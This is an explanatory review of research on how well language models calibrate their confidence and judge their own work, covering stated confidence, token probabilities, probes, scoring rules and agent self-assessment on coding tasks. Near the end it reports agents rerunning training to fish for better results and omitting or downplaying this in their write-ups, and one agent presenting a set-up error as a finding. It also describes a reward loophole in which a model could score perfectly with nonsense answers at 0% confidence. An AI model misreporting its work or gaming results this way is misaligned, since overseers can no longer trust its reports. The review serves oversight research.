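*Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* compared several of these methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. A single prompt asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording if it was unsure. The researchers took three confidence figures from each response: the stated number, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a rating that another model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave the hedging without seeing the stated number. The table gives results for seven of the models. A dash means the study has no token figure.

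| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number | ECE: hedging | ECE: tokens | AUROC: number | AUROC: hedging | AUROC: tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.149 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| Grok 3 beta | 77% | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.703 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.119 | 0.118 | – | 0.755 | 0.747 | – |
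| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 85% | 0.055 | 0.094 | – | 0.776 | 0.741 | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 92% | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.219 | 0.578 | 0.601 | 0.640 |

Averaged over all 80 models, hedging beat the next best method by roughly 10% on both measures, and the paper recommends it. But the advantage comes largely from weak models, and part of it is an artefact, because small models often ignored the instructions and Llama 4 Maverick tended to rate such responses, many of which were also wrong, as very uncertain. For the stronger models in the table, the stated number is about as good as the hedging or better. The choice of measure also matters, since GPT-4.1's token probabilities have the best ECE of the three methods but the worst AUROC.

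Larger models were generally better calibrated, but they weren't necessarily less confident. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models rose from 25% at the smallest size to 70% at 32 billion parameters, while the ECE of their stated confidence fell from 0.663 to 0.228. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average stated confidence was about 91% for the smallest model and about 93% for the larger one, so calibration improved because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. The larger model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.689 against 0.526.

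Phi-4-reasoning is an extreme case. It was right 92% of the time, so stating high confidence in every answer gives it a low ECE, but its confidence scores have an AUROC of only 0.578. An overseer who used those scores to look for errors would do little better than picking answers at random.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. A more accurate successor would look better calibrated even if it still gave 95% confidence for every answer, so AUROC is the better test of whether self-assessment has improved. The best AUROC for stated numbers in the table is 0.79, well short of a perfect 1.

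Models that reason at length before answering were clearly better calibrated than the others and slightly better at discrimination. This comparison is flawed, though, because the researchers discarded an average of 17% of responses from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, and reasoning models in particular often reached the length limit before giving either. If they reached it mostly on hard questions, their remaining questions were easier. Subject mattered too, with AUROC more than 10% higher for mathematics, physics, biology and health than for law, history, philosophy and psychology.

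The paper also tested agreement among ten extra samples, but only on the Qwen3 models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, both better than for any method that used a single response. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, agreement was better calibrated than the other methods but no better than hedging at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, so the extra samples helped less.

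### How the way of asking changes the figure

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work favouring stated confidence for models trained to follow instructions, while other papers cite evidence for token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the same set of answers can support either conclusion.

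Kim and Kang had five open models answer questions from four datasets, using a prompt that asked for a guess and the probability that it was right. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated its token probability. The average token probability was 0.732 after the original prompt, where the answer follows the word "Guess:", and 0.149 after a prompt containing only the question. This is probably because a chat model given a plain question tends to begin a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a bare answer such as "Paris". Kim and Kang traced most of the change to the wording of the instruction rather than the position of the answer.

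With the plain prompt, the two kinds of confidence differed in ECE by an average of 0.304, and changing the prompt shifted this difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189. The prompt determined which kind had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and which had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20. The AUROC result is more troubling for an overseer, because it is harder to correct confidence that ranks answers in the wrong order than confidence that is too high or too low overall.

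Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the request for confidence, for example by changing the scale or replacing "probability" with "certainty". On the paper's measure of stability, stated confidence scored 0.913 when the request for confidence changed and 0.986 when only the request for an answer changed.

The wording of an answer can affect a model's confidence in it more than whether the answer is true. Kim and Kang asked models to rate answers and found that the models gave a correct answer 11.4 percentage points more confidence in its standard form than in an alternative form that was also correct. They gave a correct answer in standard form only 5.6 points more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. In 22% of these pairs of correct and wrong answers, they gave the correct answer less confidence, and in 46% they gave both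 the same. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one.

A conversation can also change how stated confidence compares with other confidence measures. In *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence initially had an AUROC of 0.564, while token probability and P(True) were both near 0.85. After an attempt at persuasion, stated confidence rose to 0.729 and token probability fell to 0.630. The paper also shows that overconfidence isn't universal. Before the persuasion attempt, stated confidence averaged 28%, though 59% of the answers were right.

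If a hospital grades a sample of a model's answers and finds that those marked "90%" are right 80% of the time, it can treat "90%" as 80% for the prompt that produced them, but this correction may fail if someone rewrites the prompt. Kim and Kang therefore recommend setting any threshold with the prompt that will be used. Most of their results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters giving short answers, but the effect also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion.

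### Where the stated number comes from

When a model writes "90%" as its confidence in an answer, the number may come from some assessment of the answer, or it may only be the kind of number that usually follows such a request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines where the number comes from in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers asked the model trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked for a confidence rating. A model has a set of activations for each token in the text, and a mechanism called attention lets later tokens use the activations of earlier ones. The researchers could therefore change or block information at one token and see whether the rating changed.

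The important token was the line break immediately after the answer. The researchers took the activations at that line break from a question with a low rating and inserted them into a question with a high rating. The rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. Inserting activations from another high-rated question didn't have this effect. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so the model can't have processed it by then, and it seems to assess its answers whether or not it is asked to.

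In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model works out its confidence rating from scratch when asked. They blocked the token where the rating begins from attending to the question and the answer. The rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than when they blocked attention to an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, blocking attention to the line break after the answer changed about 21% of ratings. The model apparently stores an assessment just after the answer and retrieves it later. Since most ratings stayed the same when the line break was blocked, Kumaran and colleagues regard this as the main way the model produces its rating, but not the only one.

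The stored assessment contains more information than token probabilities alone. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average of the answer's token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a possible reason why models' stated confidence is often inaccurate. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how often a model was right in 50 attempts, and they trained a probe to predict this rate from the model's activations before it began to answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. A second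 probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. A comparison using ten directions for each quantity gave a similar result, with angles close to those between random sets of directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain good information about their chances of success but don't use it when they state their confidence.

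They also compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence with one that asked for a confidence and a solution. With a different method of finding the two directions, the similarity between them was as high as +0.26 for the first prompt and as low as −0.63 for the second. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their design doesn't show that reasoning causes the difference. The combined prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the instruction to solve the problem might be enough to cause it.

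Finally, they used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. Adding a suitable list of numbers to a model's activations raises or lowers the confidence it states. For each mathematics question, they chose how much to add so that the stated confidence would be close to the probe's estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

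These are large improvements, but the good estimates come from a probe that people trained on graded answers. An overseer who had the probe could read its estimates and ignore the model's stated confidence. The experiment shows that useful information exists inside the model, but not that the model can use it.

One study finds real self-assessment and the other finds that stated confidence doesn't track accuracy, but the models had different tasks. Gemma rated an existing answer, while the smaller models estimated their chance of solving a problem they hadn't attempted. Stated confidence can also come from a real assessment and still be a poor guide to accuracy, as Gemma's AUROC suggests.

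### Why training can produce overconfidence

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train them further, often with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The two kinds of training affect confidence differently.

Suppose that on some set of questions the answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that the model can't tell which questions are which. Let π be the probability it gives to A. Next-token training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so the average penalty is

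$$-0.6\log \pi - 0.4\log(1-\pi)$$

This is lowest at π = 0.6, which is calibrated. Now suppose that the model chooses A with probability π and earns one point for each correct answer. Its average reward is

$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi$$

This is highest at π = 1, so the model should always choose A. Its token probability will then approach 100% for answers that are right 60% of the time.

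GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to OpenAI charts reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Kadavath and colleagues also found poor calibration in a model trained with human feedback, but they largely corrected it on three tests by dividing the model's token scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this changes a confidence of 99% to about 86%. Such a simple correction would not have worked if the training had destroyed the information in the probabilities.

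Kalai and colleagues mainly argue that most tests encourage models to guess. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training text, so some errors are hard to avoid. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model that has had only next-token training to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model could say "I don't know" instead, but on most tests that earns nothing, while an answer with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a wild guess is at least as good. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They make the same case against scoring models on accuracy alone in their 2026 Nature article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

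They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80% likely to be right should say "I don't know", because answering would lose it an average of one point.

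This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't directly explain why they write "95%" next to a doubtful answer. Ordinary tests don't score the stated confidence, so they reward neither inflated nor accurate numbers. Later training does seem to raise stated confidence in some models. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the average was 45% to 52% on the four datasets for the version of Llama-3.1-8B with only next-token training, and 88% for the version trained to follow instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 60–67% to 88%. Mistral-7B showed no clear rise.

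Yet *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* found that Qwen3 models were better calibrated and better at discrimination after later training, for all three kinds of confidence. Reasoning models also did comparatively well in that study, although developers commonly train them with rewards for correct answers. Such rewards encourage overconfidence, but other effects of training, such as learning to check one's work, can outweigh this.

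### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can include the stated confidence in the score. Suppose that an answer has a probability η of being right and the model states a confidence c. If the penalty is the Brier score, the model loses (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. Its average loss is

$$\eta(1-c)^2 + (1-\eta)c^2 = c^2 - 2\eta c + \eta = (c-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c = η, so the model minimizes its average loss by stating its true probability of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If η is 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 100%.

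Some penalties that look sensible would train a model to exaggerate its confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

A model can improve its Brier score by using whatever information it has about which questions are hard, but a model with no such information does best by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

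Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to a model that writes its confidence as text. When the model reaches the point where the number goes, it has a probability q_i for each whole number i from 0 to 100. The training loss is the average Brier score over those possible numbers, where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

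By the calculation above, each number i has an average loss of (i/100 − η)² + η(1 − η). The total is a weighted average of these, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance. If an answer has a two-thirds chance of being right, the model should write "67". The method needs only a grade for each answer, not a correct confidence figure.

Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one set of multi-step reasoning questions, then tested them on that set and four others. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. AUROC was up to 14.4% higher than with the best competing method. Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on the set used for training, but Qwen's hardly changed on school mathematics, where two competing training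 methods did slightly better.

Reinforcement learning can use the same principle, and Miao and Ungar cite work by Bani-Harouni and colleagues that shapes rewards to produce calibrated confidence. But if the reward is based on the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and stating a confidence of 0%. This is because the average loss when confidence is accurate is η(1 − η), where η is the probability that an answer is correct, and this loss is zero when η is either 0 or 1.

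Adding a point for each correct answer closes the loophole. The average reward becomes

$$\eta - (c-\eta)^2 - \eta(1-\eta) = \eta^2 - (c-\eta)^2$$

For any given answer, the model still does best by stating a confidence c equal to η, the answer's chance of being right, which earns it η² on average. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0% now earns nothing. The model therefore gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is.

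## Whether AI agents can tell that their work has failed

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. When it stops, it usually reports that the task is done. Checking that claim takes much more effort than checking an answer to a quiz question. In software, someone may have to read a hundred changed lines in several files, and people can read a smaller share of the work as they hand over more of it. It would help if the agent, or another copy of the same model, could identify the jobs that failed.

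### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can tell that their work has failed. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require an agent to change existing code. The changes are large, averaging 107 lines across about four files, and automatic tests check whether they work.

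One agent wrote each change, or patch. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run any code, and it made its estimates under four conditions:

- Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished patch and judged whether it was correct.
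- In a second kind of review, the prompt told it to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving an estimate.

The table leaves out the estimates made during the work.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
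| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The models' average estimates were all far above the actual success rate. In ordinary review, the models gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. A second opinion from a different model wouldn't have helped much, because before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

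The AUROC figures are less certain, because there were only 22 to 35 successes per model. For GPT after ordinary review, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the model could have been guessing or moderately good at spotting failures. Of the seven such intervals Kaddour and colleagues give, only the one for Claude's bug search lies wholly above 0.5, and it starts at 0.51.

All three models had a higher AUROC when they estimated the chance of success before the work than when they did so after ordinary review, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. For example, before an agent tried to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, one model gave it a 45% chance of success because it would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing a neat patch, the model raised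 its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. None of the three differences in AUROC is statistically significant, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would favor the earlier estimates one time in eight.

The models grew more doubtful as they watched the work progress, but this mostly did not help them tell successes from failures. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was too low. Its estimates fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed, so an overseer who stopped an agent whenever the estimate dropped would have stopped good and bad work alike. Gemini became better at telling successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, but its average estimate at three quarters was still 45 points too high.

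### What rescaling can and cannot repair

After ordinary review, GPT's estimates had an expected calibration error of 0.42. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled them using the known outcomes, and the error fell to 0.01. They used a method called Platt scaling, which replaces each estimate s with

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where a and b are the two constants that best fit the graded results.

The improvement came entirely from the record of which patches had worked. If a is positive, the formula always turns a higher estimate into a higher probability, so the patches stay in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.58.

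To see what this means for an overseer, suppose that a reviewer gives 50 patches an 80% chance of working and another 50 a 66% chance, and that 21 patches in the first group and 14 in the second work. The average estimate is 73%, 35 of the 100 patches work, and the AUROC is 0.58, as for GPT. Rescaling changes the 80% estimates to 42% and the 66% estimates to 28%, which reduces the calibration error from 0.38 to zero.

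An outside record has corrected the average, so the overseer now knows that most of the patches fail. Somebody who believed the original figures might have installed them all. But the model still can't identify which patches fail. In the higher group, 29 of the 50 patches are broken, and 14 in the lower group work, so the overseer can't safely accept the first group or discard the second without checking.

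Even if the estimates had contained no information, rescaling would have made them perfectly calibrated by turning every one into 35%. A low calibration error after rescaling is therefore no evidence that a model can assess its own work.

The figure of 0.01 is probably also too good to expect in use. Kaddour and colleagues do not mention testing the fitted formula on separate tasks. With 35 successes in 100 tasks, the margin of error on the success rate is about 9 percentage points, so the rescaled estimates could easily be several points off on new tasks.

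Unlike rescaling, searching for bugs could in principle reveal a fault in a particular patch. One patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new kind of identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

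Whether this happened often enough to matter depends on the model. Compared with ordinary review, the bug search lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones. Subtracting about 12 points from every estimate would have had nearly the same effect, and rescaling worked much better than the bug search, which left a calibration error of 0.30. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two models found real faults. But with so few tasks, neither difference is statistically significant. The bug search cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

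Unlike many agents in practice, these reviewers hadn't written the patch and couldn't run it, so the results may understate what an agent can tell about work it has done and tested itself.

### Agents judging their own work in progress

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had agents assess their own work as they did it. Five OpenAI and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related set of programming problems. The agents could run code, using up to 70 commands. They estimated their chance of success after each command and again after submitting their work.

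All ten models were overconfident. Only four were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than after their first command, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know the problem. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC improved at first. It then fell as their confidence in the failing work caught up. Several of them recovered some of this loss when asked to reflect on the finished work. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

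The Sonnet models grew more confident, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 grew more doubtful in the other experiment. The difference may come from the models, but the procedures also differed. The Sonnet agents rated their own progress, while Opus rated another agent's, with a prompt that told it to consider signs of confusion. An overseer can't assume that a model will err in the same direction in both roles.

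### Betting on success

Barkan and colleagues also examined how models use estimates of their own success. They first asked models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Larger and newer models generally weren't better at this, except among the Claude models. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it could.

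They then offered the models contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and a model that declined earned nothing. Each run had nine contracts, and the model could see how its earlier ones had turned out. To build the runs, the researchers took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so exactly half of all the contracts were worth accepting. (Two models released later got slightly altered sets.)

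If a model accepts a share a of the solvable tasks and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average, and so does a model that declines everything. Perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts however often it failed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profit rose even though its estimates had not become any better at separating solvable from unsolvable tasks. This is possible because a model gains nothing from telling the two kinds apart if it accepts every contract. Under the formula, a model that accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones earns 15 cents per contract. Sonnet could tell the two kinds apart to some extent from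 the start, and failing led it to use that ability.

Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate stayed above the true 50%. Barkan and colleagues nevertheless call the models' decisions approximately rational, given those estimates. They found that each model accepted nearly all contracts with estimates above a certain cut-off and declined nearly all those below it. The cut-off was fairly steady, though it could vary with the model's profit so far.

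A cut-off implies how much a model minds losing. At a cut-off of p, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p \times (\text{value of winning \$1}) = (1-p) \times (\text{cost of losing \$1})$$

A model that weighed gains and losses equally would have a cut-off of 50%. A cut-off of 70% means a loss matters about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as a gain. The models' cut-offs were generally cautious, and the researchers conclude that the models are averse to risk.

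Calling the models "rational" here mainly means that they were consistent, because any cut-off between 0% and 100% fits some way of weighing gains against losses. Their caution also has other possible explanations. The prompt told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and a model might have learned that its estimates were too high and become choosier without lowering the numbers it stated.

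The consistency is still informative because it links stated confidence to behaviour. A model that estimates a 90% chance of success on a task it can't do will usually accept the task. For the same reason, an agent that has to decide when to ask for help would probably ask too rarely, even if it reasoned soundly from its estimate to its decision.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the newer ones succeed much more often. According to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark Kaddour and colleagues took their tasks from. The test conditions may have differed, but the old success rates of 22% to 35% are clearly out of date.

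The old gap between predicted and actual success is therefore also out of date. A correction fitted to GPT-5.2-Codex would be badly wrong for a model that solves 80% of the tasks, because it would give most of that model's patches about a 35% chance of success. As with single questions, an overseer would most want to know a newer agent's AUROC.

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested more recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That result does not show whether the models could tell that their work fell short.

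Models can also be biased when judging their own work. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models preferred their own answers even when these were objectively worse. This suggests that a model may choose poorly between its own draft and a colleague's. But preferring an answer is different from estimating its chance of success, so a model could rank its own draft too high and still recognise that neither draft is good enough.

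Kaddour and colleagues used only 25 tasks to test whether such a bias could explain the overconfidence they had found. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches did work more often than Gemini's in the main experiment, so part of GPT's apparent favouritism may have been good judgment. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

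In Epoch's earlier round of work tests, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The round included a clear case of an agent failing to notice its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented this as a key finding about what those models could do.

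In another Epoch test, the agents did recognise the problem. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a model. Fable 5's method did not improve training, and Sol's improved it slightly, apparently by copying earlier methods. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

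Either write-up would have misled an overseer, although the agent had the relevant information. Better self-assessment would have helped only if the agent had also included it in the report. In Astra's pilot experiment, by contrast, the agent's belief was itself wrong, so an honest report of it would have been wrong too.

Neither case compares an agent's estimates with its outcomes over many tasks, so the two cases can't replace the older figures for calibration and AUROC. Misreporting may be becoming less common, though. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such models might disclose reruns like Fable 5's or not attempt them, but they could still mistake a faulty set-up for a discovery.

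## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than an outsider can

An overseer who wants to know which of a model's answers are wrong could have a second model read each question and answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right. If those estimates are as good as the first model's own, the overseer doesn't need the first model's self-knowledge. The first model's estimates are worth having only if they take less compute or if the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

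A fair test has to account for differences in skill between models. A strong model may spot a weak model's errors because it knows more about the subject, which is not evidence about the weak model's access to itself. Researchers therefore have several models predict one another's errors as well as their own, and check whether the self-predictions are more accurate than differences in skill would explain.

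### Learning from graded histories

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test with predictors that learn from a model's past answers:

1. A model answers questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, in its own words.
2. A judge model that has the correct answers marks each response right or wrong.
3. The researchers show a language model about 10,000 of these questions and responses, with the name of the model that wrote them, and train it to say "yes" if the response is right and "no" if it is wrong.
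4. On about 3,500 new questions, they take the probability of "yes" as the predictor's confidence.

In another version, the predictor sees only the question and estimates whether the named model will get it right. This tests privileged access better, because a predictor that sees the answer can check it against its own knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues compared two models of similar size, Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Each model saw only the question and predicted whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time. Neither figure is impressive, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a correct answer would have done at least as well. AUROC is more informative because such a program would score only 0.5.

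| Predictor | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, answer shown | Qwen's results, answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the questions right. Qwen also judged Llama's answers better than its own. Similarly, the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested judged people's answers better than their own.

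Given only the question, the two models did about equally well, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. Their figures are consistent with models having a small amount. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, its lead over Llama should be similar on both sets of results, but it was 0.031 on Qwen's own and 0.006 on Llama's. The two models averaged 0.755 when predicting themselves and 0.743 when predicting each other. Two pairs of smaller models show the same pattern, at 0.729 against 0.720 and 0.738 against 0.733. Differences this small could be due to chance.

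Training might have hidden some self-knowledge that the models already had, so Xiao and colleagues also had five small models judge one another's answers without training them first. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, including its own, but it judged its own answers least well.

### One predictor for many models

If it matters little which model makes the predictions, a single predictor can learn from the mistakes of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded histories of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On new MMLU questions, this generalized predictor had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 and an average AUROC of 0.866. Predictors trained on one model each had an ECE of 0.026 and an AUROC of 0.825. The generalized predictor had the higher AUROC for all eight models. It also had a higher AUROC than a copy of Qwen3-8B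 trained only to predict itself (0.867 versus 0.835).

The researchers then used the predictor to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to withhold, so that no more than 5% of the remaining answers would be wrong. The share of questions the system could answer was 30.0 percentage points higher with the generalized predictor than with Llama's own confidence, and 10.8 points higher than with a predictor trained on Llama alone.

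The larger gain doesn't show that outsiders can predict a model's errors better than the model can, because Llama's own confidence came from asking it, without any training, whether its answer was right. That confidence had an AUROC of only 0.584, compared with 0.788 after Llama was trained on its graded answers. Untrained self-assessment worked better for Qwen3-32B, with an AUROC of 0.861. This was close to the 0.877 of the generalized predictor, which hadn't been trained on that model's answers. The generalized predictor was better calibrated, though, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.074.

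Xiao and colleagues also tested what information the generalized predictor relies on. When it predicted the results of Llama3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.781 given the question alone, 0.852 given the question and the option the model had chosen, and 0.890 given the full response. So the difficulty of the question, the predictor's own ability to answer it and the wording of the response all helped. Removing the answering model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847 when the predictor was given the question and the chosen option. The predictor seems to learn mostly what language models in general get wrong. Its calibration was worse on a kind of question it had not trained on.

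### Information a model contains and information it reports

The models in these experiments gave their predictions as output. A probe reads a model's activations instead. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in a list of activations h by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit a set of graded answers. The probed model doesn't have to state a confidence, or even be able to, so a probe can use information that the model contains but doesn't report.

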